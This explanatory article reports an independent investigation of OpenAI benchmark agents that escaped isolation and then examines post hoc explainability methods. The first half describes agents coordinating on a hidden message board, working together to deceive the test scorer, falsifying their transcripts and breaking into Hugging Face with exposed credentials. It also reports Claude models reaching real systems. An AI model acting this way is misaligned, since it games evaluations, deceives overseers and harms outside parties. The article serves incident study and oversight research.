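In July 2026 OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but many found a way to communicate, and hundreds went on to break into Hugging Face.

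OpenAI brought in three outside investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based mainly on two sources: about 1,300 transcripts with their reasoning traces, and a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised inside a system for distributing software packages. The copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which together made up just over 70,000 separate messages and files. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on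 GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI starts launching tens of thousands of agents |
| 8 July, evening | An agent that has concluded its task is impossible asks for help, which starts the main board |
| 9 July | Agents begin large joint projects to deceive the program that scores the test |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet |
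| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent finds a way to read files on a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Another agent becomes able to run its own code there, and the attack spreads |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, including the main coordinators, for reasons the investigators could not establish |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own forensic analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the break-in and concentrated on how the agents behaved.

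Cotra wrote afterwards that she had been wrong about five things when the investigation started. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, that reports of agents leaving notes for one another might be garbled, and that the agents were stealing answers. In fact, there were more agents, they communicated more, and they had a different goal. She had also underestimated how willing some agents were to risk failing their own tasks to help others, and how much effort they put into falsifying their records. Someone with her original expectations could have read a few dozen runs and found little reason to change them.

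### Checking what was missing

The investigators initially had too few transcripts to correct such a picture. On their first visit they received about 280, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit they checked the set against the message board by taking 100 random messages and looking in the set for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

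OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It had found these with a simple search for any run that mentioned the board. The investigators drew another 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and an AI analyst searched every transcript for the action that had written each message. It found the exact action for 93 of them. For about six more it found the agent that had probably written the message but not the action, and for one it found nothing. (The itemised results add up to 101, so there is a small counting error somewhere.)

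Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. These are reasonable estimates, although 93 successes in 100 are compatible with a true share between about 86% and 97%. The check also covers only agents that posted on the board. If an agent attacked Hugging Face without posting anything, sampling more messages would not reveal that its transcript was missing.

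The records of some runs had gaps. The agents' computer environments sometimes reset, which erased recent steps from both the transcript and the agent's memory but left its messages on the board. One agent noted in its reasoning that it saw messages it did not remember sending. Other transcripts broke off early, in one case at least two hours before the agent's last message. Wijk and colleagues found weak evidence that the agents' tampering had caused some of the resets. If so, the missing tenth is not a random sample of what the agents did, and the 90% figure is a poor guide to how often tampering would appear in the records.

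The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see the time, such as in a website's reply. If a run showed 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160, they would put step 120 at 14:10. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the worst estimate was off by about nine hours, and because known times tend to cluster, the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without one. The chronology of the attack is therefore fairly reliable at the scale of hours, but it would be risky to use it to decide which of two agents acted first within the same minute.

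At first, it was also hard to tell which agent had written a message, because any agent could post under any name. One agent impersonated another by accident, and some agents later began signing their messages cryptographically. The investigators became more confident that a name usually referred to one agent once they could trace messages to transcripts.

The agents also used other channels, including a second board on the same system and files on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the package system. Wijk and colleagues think only a small minority took place elsewhere.

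Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would be harder to notice. Agents could also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed, and they consider it unlikely that the copy was materially altered.

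Investigators can also miss an incident because their search left out the transcripts that recorded it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It reported three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, though it could have missed some too.

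### Why the agents attacked

In an early account of the Hugging Face attack, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark.

The investigators reached a different conclusion. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained illegitimately, so they did not just submit it. Many could not obtain the flag legitimately because their tasks were impossible (ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% are). The agents therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not actually checking transcripts this way, and the calculated flags would have earned full marks.

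Most of the evidence for this comes from reasoning traces. An AI analyst labelled the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons.

| Stated reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
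| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analyst judged that the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer for around 60% of the agents, and to find solutions or other runs for roughly 30%. The earlier account was therefore incomplete rather than entirely wrong. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another run's records to learn about the scorer.

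Anthropic withdrew a claim about its models' motives that it had based on their reasoning traces. In July it said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In a later assessment, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

After Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public website, Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

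The researchers also edited the transcript and let the model continue from a point just before it committed to the upload. Adding signs that the target was real raised the share of continuations that acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of continuations either way. An explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its belief in a simulation therefore seems to explain the behaviour only partly, if at all.

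This kind of experiment tests a proposed reason more directly than reading the trace does. But an edited transcript can't perfectly reproduce the original situation, and the earlier part of the run may already push the model towards continuing. Anthropic also used language models to grade most of the results and could not check all of their judgements by hand. It says it still trusts reasoning traces and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That preference is slightly odd after the July mistake, although all four methods, which also include examining the model's internal activity, have serious limits.

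Wijk and colleagues could not have run the same experiment on most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident. OpenAI says its own researchers could not use it either.

### AI analysts and their mistakes

Most of the Hugging Face transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word-pieces that a model reads and writes). Even at an average of 1 million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full time at 250 words a minute.

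The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free. For each kind of behaviour they wanted to find, such as deceiving humans, Sol searched every transcript and rated each passage it picked out on a scale of 1 to 5. Other agents studied the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports. The investigators read selected extracts and many of the board's messages themselves.

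The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had thought about alerting a human produced ten results, of which only three to six were genuine, and none of those agents alerted anyone. The search for falsified entries missed some that the investigators knew about from other sources.

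Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, reviewing the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the action.

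More data doesn't cancel out errors like these. If every analyst makes the same charitable assumption, a thousand pages of analysis will repeat it, and an investigator who samples ten pages may see nothing inconsistent. Using Sol also creates a conflict of interest, since it was one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators did not notice Sol lying, but they say they might have missed it. One improvement would be to give some of the same transcripts to another developer's model and have people read the cases on which the two disagree, although models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

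Some of the findings depend on the analysts more than others do. The evidence for the board and the break-in comes from messages that people can read and from Hugging Face's own records. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from an automated search and could be somewhat wrong. Claims about how often agents had a particular motive, or that they rarely tried to deceive humans, deserve the most caution. Wijk and colleagues say they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand, but that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

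### What outside investigators can see

OpenAI agreed to seven questions, including which models took part, what they did and whether they concealed it. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. It excluded similar behaviour during training, which had begun by May, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It also did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The report can therefore explain a good deal about one week in July, but it gives little basis for predicting whether such an incident will happen again.

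Shortly before this investigation began, METR had described what a fuller one would need. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would first establish what happened, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the developer's remedies address it.

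| What METR wants investigators to have | What they had in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reproduce incidents | Transcripts with a bit over 90% of the activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
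| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the scope |

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was one of this narrower kind, and it shows why a quick first report should be open to revision: the investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had successfully falsified entries.

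Access also depends on the company's goodwill. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and limited direct quotations from the reasoning traces to thirty. The investigators were free to say whether it had removed anything important, and they report that it had not, except where noted. They took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected their judgement calls while drafting and editing.

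The terms vary between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from an internal Anthropic document. Anthropic could block publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. Readers know roughly how much they are missing but can't check whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions.

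Anthropic has signed an agreement that covers Anthropic's own four hacking incidents and gives METR broader access than OpenAI's investigators had. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. METR could therefore look for a wider pattern, which the Hugging Face investigators were not allowed to do.

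## Explaining a learned system after the fact

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to infer the agents' motives because a language model, unlike some other kinds of autonomous system, doesn't store its reasons in a form that anyone can look up.

### Systems that record their reasons

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that will reach a goal. Engineers write down the goal, the possible actions and the rule for choosing between them, so the planner can keep a record of every choice. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) say such a record needs to include the alternatives the planner compared, why it chose one, the outcome it predicted, and how it changed the plan when the outcome was different.

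Suppose a planner ran the nightly backup and found the disk full. Its record might show that compressing logs would free 5 gigabytes, deleting old files would free 40, and the backup needed 20, so it chose deletion. An operator who reads this can predict that the planner would have compressed the logs if the backup had needed only 4 gigabytes, provided that its rule is to compress when both options free enough space. Langley and colleagues suggest judging explanations partly by whether people can predict the system's behaviour afterwards.

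The record is less helpful when the planner depends on a learned component. Winikoff's *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* describes a hypothetical self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. When an investigator asks why it didn't stop, the car reports that another car was close behind and that it had no alternative manoeuvre. Further questions reveal that it gave priority to avoiding other cars because its image-recognition component had not classified the pedestrian, who was carrying packages, as human. The planner can report what it believed, but the network that supplied the belief has only its weights and the numbers it calculated from the image, with no list of goals and reasons.

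People who want to know why a network produced an output need a post hoc explanation, an account of a system's behaviour that a separate step or method produces afterwards. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and it is faithful to the degree that it reflects what caused the behaviour.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes an explanation that was useful because it was implausible. A program sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and got 94% of new messages right. The explanation showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group. An explanation that highlighted "God" and "faith" would have been more plausible but would have hidden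 the fault.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro and colleagues found this fault with a method they call LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single input. For a message, it works like this:

1. Treat each word as a part that can be present or absent.
2. Make several thousand variants of the message by deleting random sets of words.
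3. Run the original model on each variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight that falls as its distance *D* from the original message grows: *weight = e<sup>−D²/σ²</sup>*.
5. Pick a small number of words and fit a formula that adds up one coefficient for each word present, choosing the coefficients to minimise the total error.

*total error = sum over variants of [ weight × (model's output − formula's output)² ]*

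The coefficients are the explanation. A coefficient of 0.4 for "Posting" would mean that deleting the word lowers the model's predicted probability of atheism by about 0.4, at least for messages similar to this one.

The user has to choose the parts, the number of words and the width *σ*, and these choices can prevent LIME from finding the real reason. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME divides a picture into patches and greys some of them out, but no single patch makes a photograph sepia. LIME's formula also adds up separate effects, so it can't describe a word such as "not", which reverses the effect of other words. LIME can measure how well its formula fits the variants, so the user can see when the fit is bad. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the variants are a random sample, so the explanation is uncertain.

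### Dividing the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME and five other methods all explain an output as a sum of credits, one for each feature (a separate piece of the input, such as a word or an applicant's income). They proposed SHAP, which sets the credits with a formula from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the team and the model's output as the winnings:

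1. Start with the model's average output, before revealing any features.
2. Reveal the features one at a time, and credit each with the change it makes to the expected output.
3. Do this for every possible order and average each feature's credits.

If *S* is the set of features already revealed and *v*(*S*) is the expected output given those features, then

*credit of feature i = average over all orders of [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]*

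The credits add up to the difference between this output and the average one. Lundberg and Lee also require that a missing feature gets no credit, and that a feature's credit doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes as much as before or more. They showed that only Shapley's formula meets all three conditions. With 20 features there are more than a million possible sets *S*, so software usually estimates the credits from a sample.

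The proof applies only after someone has chosen how to calculate *v*. A model can't run with some of its inputs missing, so the software has to fill in values for the withheld features, and there are two standard ways to do this.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose a model has two features, *x1* and *x2*, each of which is 0 or 1 with an average of 0.5. The model outputs *x1* and ignores *x2*, but the two always have the same value in the data. How much credit does each feature deserve when both are 1?

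The interventional definition fills in a missing feature from its overall distribution, whatever the value of the revealed feature. The conditional definition uses only values that occur together with the revealed feature's value.

| Features revealed | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x1* = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *x2* = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
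| Both | 1 | 1 |

The definitions differ only in the third row. In the data, *x1* is always 1 when *x2* is 1, so the conditional definition gives an expected output of 1. The inputs can be revealed in two orders, and each line below starts with the order that reveals *x1* first.

Interventional:

*credit of x1 = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5*

*credit of x2 = ½ [(1 − 1) + (0.5 − 0.5)] = 0*

Conditional:

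*credit of x1 = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25*

*credit of x2 = ½ [(1 − 1) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.25*

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The interventional credits show how the output changes when somebody changes one input and holds the other fixed. The conditional credits show how much an observer can learn about the output from each input's value, given how the inputs normally vary together. The model never uses *x2*, yet someone who sees only *x2* can predict the model's output perfectly.

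Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to argue for the interventional definition, on the grounds that a feature the model ignores shouldn't get credit. The effect also appears when the features agree less often, as in a version of the example from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023). If they agree 80% of the time, *x2* gets a conditional credit of 0.15. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations but simplify the calculation by assuming features are independent, which gives the interventional version. A user who relies on the definition may therefore misread the software's output.

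The interventional definition requires running the model on combinations of features that never occur, such as *x1* = 0 and *x2* = 1. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that the model was trained on little or no data of this kind, so its outputs may be meaningless. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional definition in risk management for this reason. That definition requires estimating how all the features vary together, which is also hard to do accurately, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats both difficulties as serious.

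Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional rankings should depend on the purpose. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than following the conditional one. This was almost guaranteed, because for such a simple model the interventional credit equals the change in the prediction when a feature is set to its average. In another test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40. The interventional ranking therefore suits a rejected applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's model, while the conditional ranking is more useful to a biologist,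 who is more interested in the genes than in the model.

An operator may need answers to both questions. Conditional credits are informative while new cases resemble the old data, but *x2* would become useless for predicting the output if a distribution shift broke its correlation with *x1*.

### Why a good fit is not enough

Suppose an operator doesn't know how this model works and has 1,000 records, in all of which *x1* and *x2* agree. "It outputs *x1*", "it outputs *x2*" and "it outputs their average" each fit every record. If a case arrives with *x1* = 1 and *x2* = 0, they predict 1, 0 and 0.5. The general argument against trusting post hoc explanations goes like this:

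1. People fit a post hoc explanation to behaviour they have observed.
2. Many different accounts fit that behaviour equally well.
3. Those accounts disagree about cases nobody has observed.
4. A good fit alone is therefore no reason to trust an explanation's predictions.

The first premise is clearly true of LIME. It is less true of methods that use the network's weights or internal activity directly, though people still have to interpret the resulting numbers. It doesn't apply to the planner, whose record contains the values on which it based its choice.

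Experiments support the second premise. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small trained networks and found many different parts of the same network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each part also had several valid interpretations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scan study in which a dead fish appeared to respond to photographs, treats this as a statistical problem. It distinguishes between having too many explanations that fit, having none that fits well, and measuring something other than what the claim is about. In the third case, for instance, a researcher may be able to detect a concept in a network's activity even though the network doesn't use it.

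The third premise is too strong. Two explanations can describe different mechanisms and still predict the same output for every input, so choosing the wrong one does no harm until somebody modifies the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* claims only that competing explanations can make different predictions on unseen data. But an operator who has only the records usually can't tell whether they will, so the conclusion still holds.

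The argument also applies to scientific theories and to forecasts from a system's past record, which all need an assumption about how new cases relate to old ones. So explanations can still be useful, but people should test them on cases that weren't used to produce them.

Researchers who have access to the model and know which change to try can create such cases instead of waiting for them. Running the model once with *x1* = 1 and *x2* = 0 would eliminate two of the three accounts. Anthropic did something similar when it edited Claude Mythos 5's transcript to test whether the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation explained its attack.

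Testing an explanation by changing the input takes many runs when there are many possible changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many are needed to check whether a fairly smooth model reacts to small changes in ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark. About 20,000 runs would detect a reaction more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number rises exponentially with the number of features, and the text an agent reads has far more than ten parts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also found that many incompatible explanations passed strict tests involving interventions inside a network. For prediction, the explanations that pass need to agree only about the cases the operator will meet, but the operator may not know those cases in advance.

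### Explanations that ignore the model

Some methods fail a much easier test, which is whether the explanation depends on the model at all. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. In a picture of a bird, a convincing map outlines the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several kinds of map in two ways.

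"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of maps that are meant to highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the maps before and after. The second shuffles the labels on the training images, trains a new network on them, and compares its maps with those of the original network. The new network memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than guessing on new images. A map that reflects what the network learned should change substantially in both tests.

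Maps from the plain gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, changed when the weights were changed. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses a late layer of the network to mark broader regions. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on its way back through the network, produced nearly the same map whatever happened to the weights. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its map still showed the outline of the bird, but no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for or against the answer. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any information about the network, produces similar pictures.

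Later work has made the results for individual methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, so the result depends partly on the task. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies the test, to a network designed to show which patches of an image it uses, and treats the large change in the maps as evidence that they mark what the model uses. This slightly overstates what the test shows. A map that passes depends on the model but could still be wrong, since a map of random dots generated from the model's weights would also change.

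### Explanations that disagree

Users might reasonably trust an explanation more if several methods produced it. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

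The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets of tables, text and images. When the methods ranked the 11 most important words for a program that sorts news articles, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed well when ranking large patches (a correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and another gradient method showed almost no agreement when ranking single pixels (0.001). So disagreement depends heavily on the size of the parts being ranked.

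They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 or 25 practitioners (the paper gives both numbers) and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, since the two sets of credits for *x1* and *x2* disagree and both are right. Practitioners' mistake was to treat the methods as competing answers to one question. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them, but such agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness, because the methods could still miss the same thing.

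### What feature credits cannot show

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a large family of methods can fail even at simple questions about a model, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The method is complete, meaning that its credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline data.
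- The method is linear, meaning that if a model just adds up separate effects, each feature's credit depends only on its own effect.
- The feature can vary continuously around the case in question, and the baseline includes values further away.
- The possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple bent lines elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks are.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. The core of the proof needs only one feature, such as income. Suppose income runs from 0 to 1, with the applicant at 1 and the baseline at 0. Model A's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as income increases. Model B's score rises from 0 to 2 by the halfway point, then falls back to 1.

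| | Score at baseline | Score for the applicant | Credit for income | Effect of slightly more income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 1 | Score rises |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 1 | Score falls |

Completeness forces the credit to be 1 in both cases, so nobody can tell from the credit which way the score will move. The theorem generalises this to any two behaviours near the case. If a test based on the credits recognises one behaviour with probability *a* and the other with probability *b*, whichever models happen to be involved, then

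*a + b ≤ 1*

Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no such test can guarantee anything better than a guess.

This worst-case result doesn't show whether ordinary training produces models like B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well explanation methods predicted which way the output would move if a feature rose, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image tests used single pixels as features, which few users care about, so the tabular results are more relevant to most decisions.

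The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, which all these methods describe correctly, and a gradient is reliable for small enough changes. SHAP also still credits each feature with a share of the gap between this output and the average, as it is defined to do. People go wrong when they use those shares to answer a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. That doesn't follow, because changing a feature can change the output even when its credit is zero.

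Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly explained these failures more precisely without removing them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here presumably means that the ranking puts every pair in order. If *x1* and *x2* are strongly correlated, one training run may produce a model that uses *x1*, and the next an equally accurate one that uses *x2*. A faithful ranking has to put *x1* first for one model and *x2* first for the other, so it can't be stable. This is less of a problem for an operator with one fixed model, but when a model is updated, a ranking from last month's version may be wrong for this month's.

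One response is to give credit to whole groups of correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) takes this approach and shows that crediting features individually fails even for very simple functions with a single correlated group. In the example, *x1* and *x2* would share a credit of 0.5 under either definition. This removes the disagreement, but the operator can't use the shared credit to predict what will happen when the two features stop varying together.

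### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued against relying on after-the-fact explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An explanation that matched a model in every case could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and users won't know which ones. Rudin therefore recommends models designed to be interpretable, such as short lists of rules, in which the explanation is the procedure that makes the decision.

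One of Rudin's examples is a set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences, and no arrest for everyone else. She reports that they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use, though that doesn't make them fair or accurate enough to use in court. Anyone can work out what the rules will predict for a given person and object to a particular rule.

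Rudin argues that people don't generally have to give up accuracy to get a readable model, at least for tables of meaningful features. She reasons that many different models often do equally well on the same data, so one of them is likely to be simple. *The Attribution Impossibility* starts from the same fact, which also makes it harder to explain any one of those models.

The usual reply is that for many tasks no such model exists. Krishna and colleagues note that deep networks are often more accurate than simpler models, and the gap is widest for images and language. Nobody has written a list of rules that can repair code from a bug report. Networks like the one in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* partly address the problem, since their structure shows which parts of an image contribute to the result, but people still can't follow how the network evaluates each part.

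Rudin's argument is strong when a bank or court chooses a complicated model for a job that a few rules could do. It helps less when someone needs a language model because the work involves reading and writing. That person can still move some decisions out of the network, for instance with a written rule that allows the backup agent to delete only files that already have two good copies.

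## Whether explanations improve prediction

Operators who need a language model can't replace it with a short list of rules, but they can test the explanations that come with its answers. One test is whether people who read an explanation predict the model's behaviour better than people who don't. Researchers ran versions of this test in four papers from 2026, with results ranging from large gains in prediction to none.

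### Measuring what an explanation adds

Counterfactual simulatability is how accurately a predictor, who may be a person or another model, can say what a model would do in a counterfactual, which is a changed version of a situation. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and explains that the applicant earns too little. A researcher shows the predictor the application and the refusal, then asks whether the model would still refuse if the applicant earned more but had been in the job for less time.

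A predictor might have guessed correctly without the explanation, so researchers measure accuracy both with and without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement that was possible:

*normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the predictor makes a third fewer mistakes, so the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation made no difference to accuracy, and a negative gain means it made predictions worse.

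The raw accuracies also help in interpreting the gain. A rise from 95% to 97% is a gain of 40%, which looks better than the rise from 70% to 80% but corrects far fewer predictions. When accuracy is already high, a few lucky guesses can also change the gain substantially.

### Explaining a choice between two answers

Mayne and colleagues turned records from seven public datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. For most questions, the counterfactual was a real record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. This avoids medically impossible patients, which can appear when software changes features at random.

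The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. Each model answered both questions in a pair and explained its first answer. Five other models, most of them fairly small, then predicted the second answer with and without that explanation. The table shows the five predictors' average results for six of the 18 models.

| Model that explained itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong despite the explanation |
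|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 37%. The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but above a modest size, bigger models did not consistently give better ones. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

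The averages combine subjects with very different results. The gain was 43% on diabetes questions but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma models made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30%.

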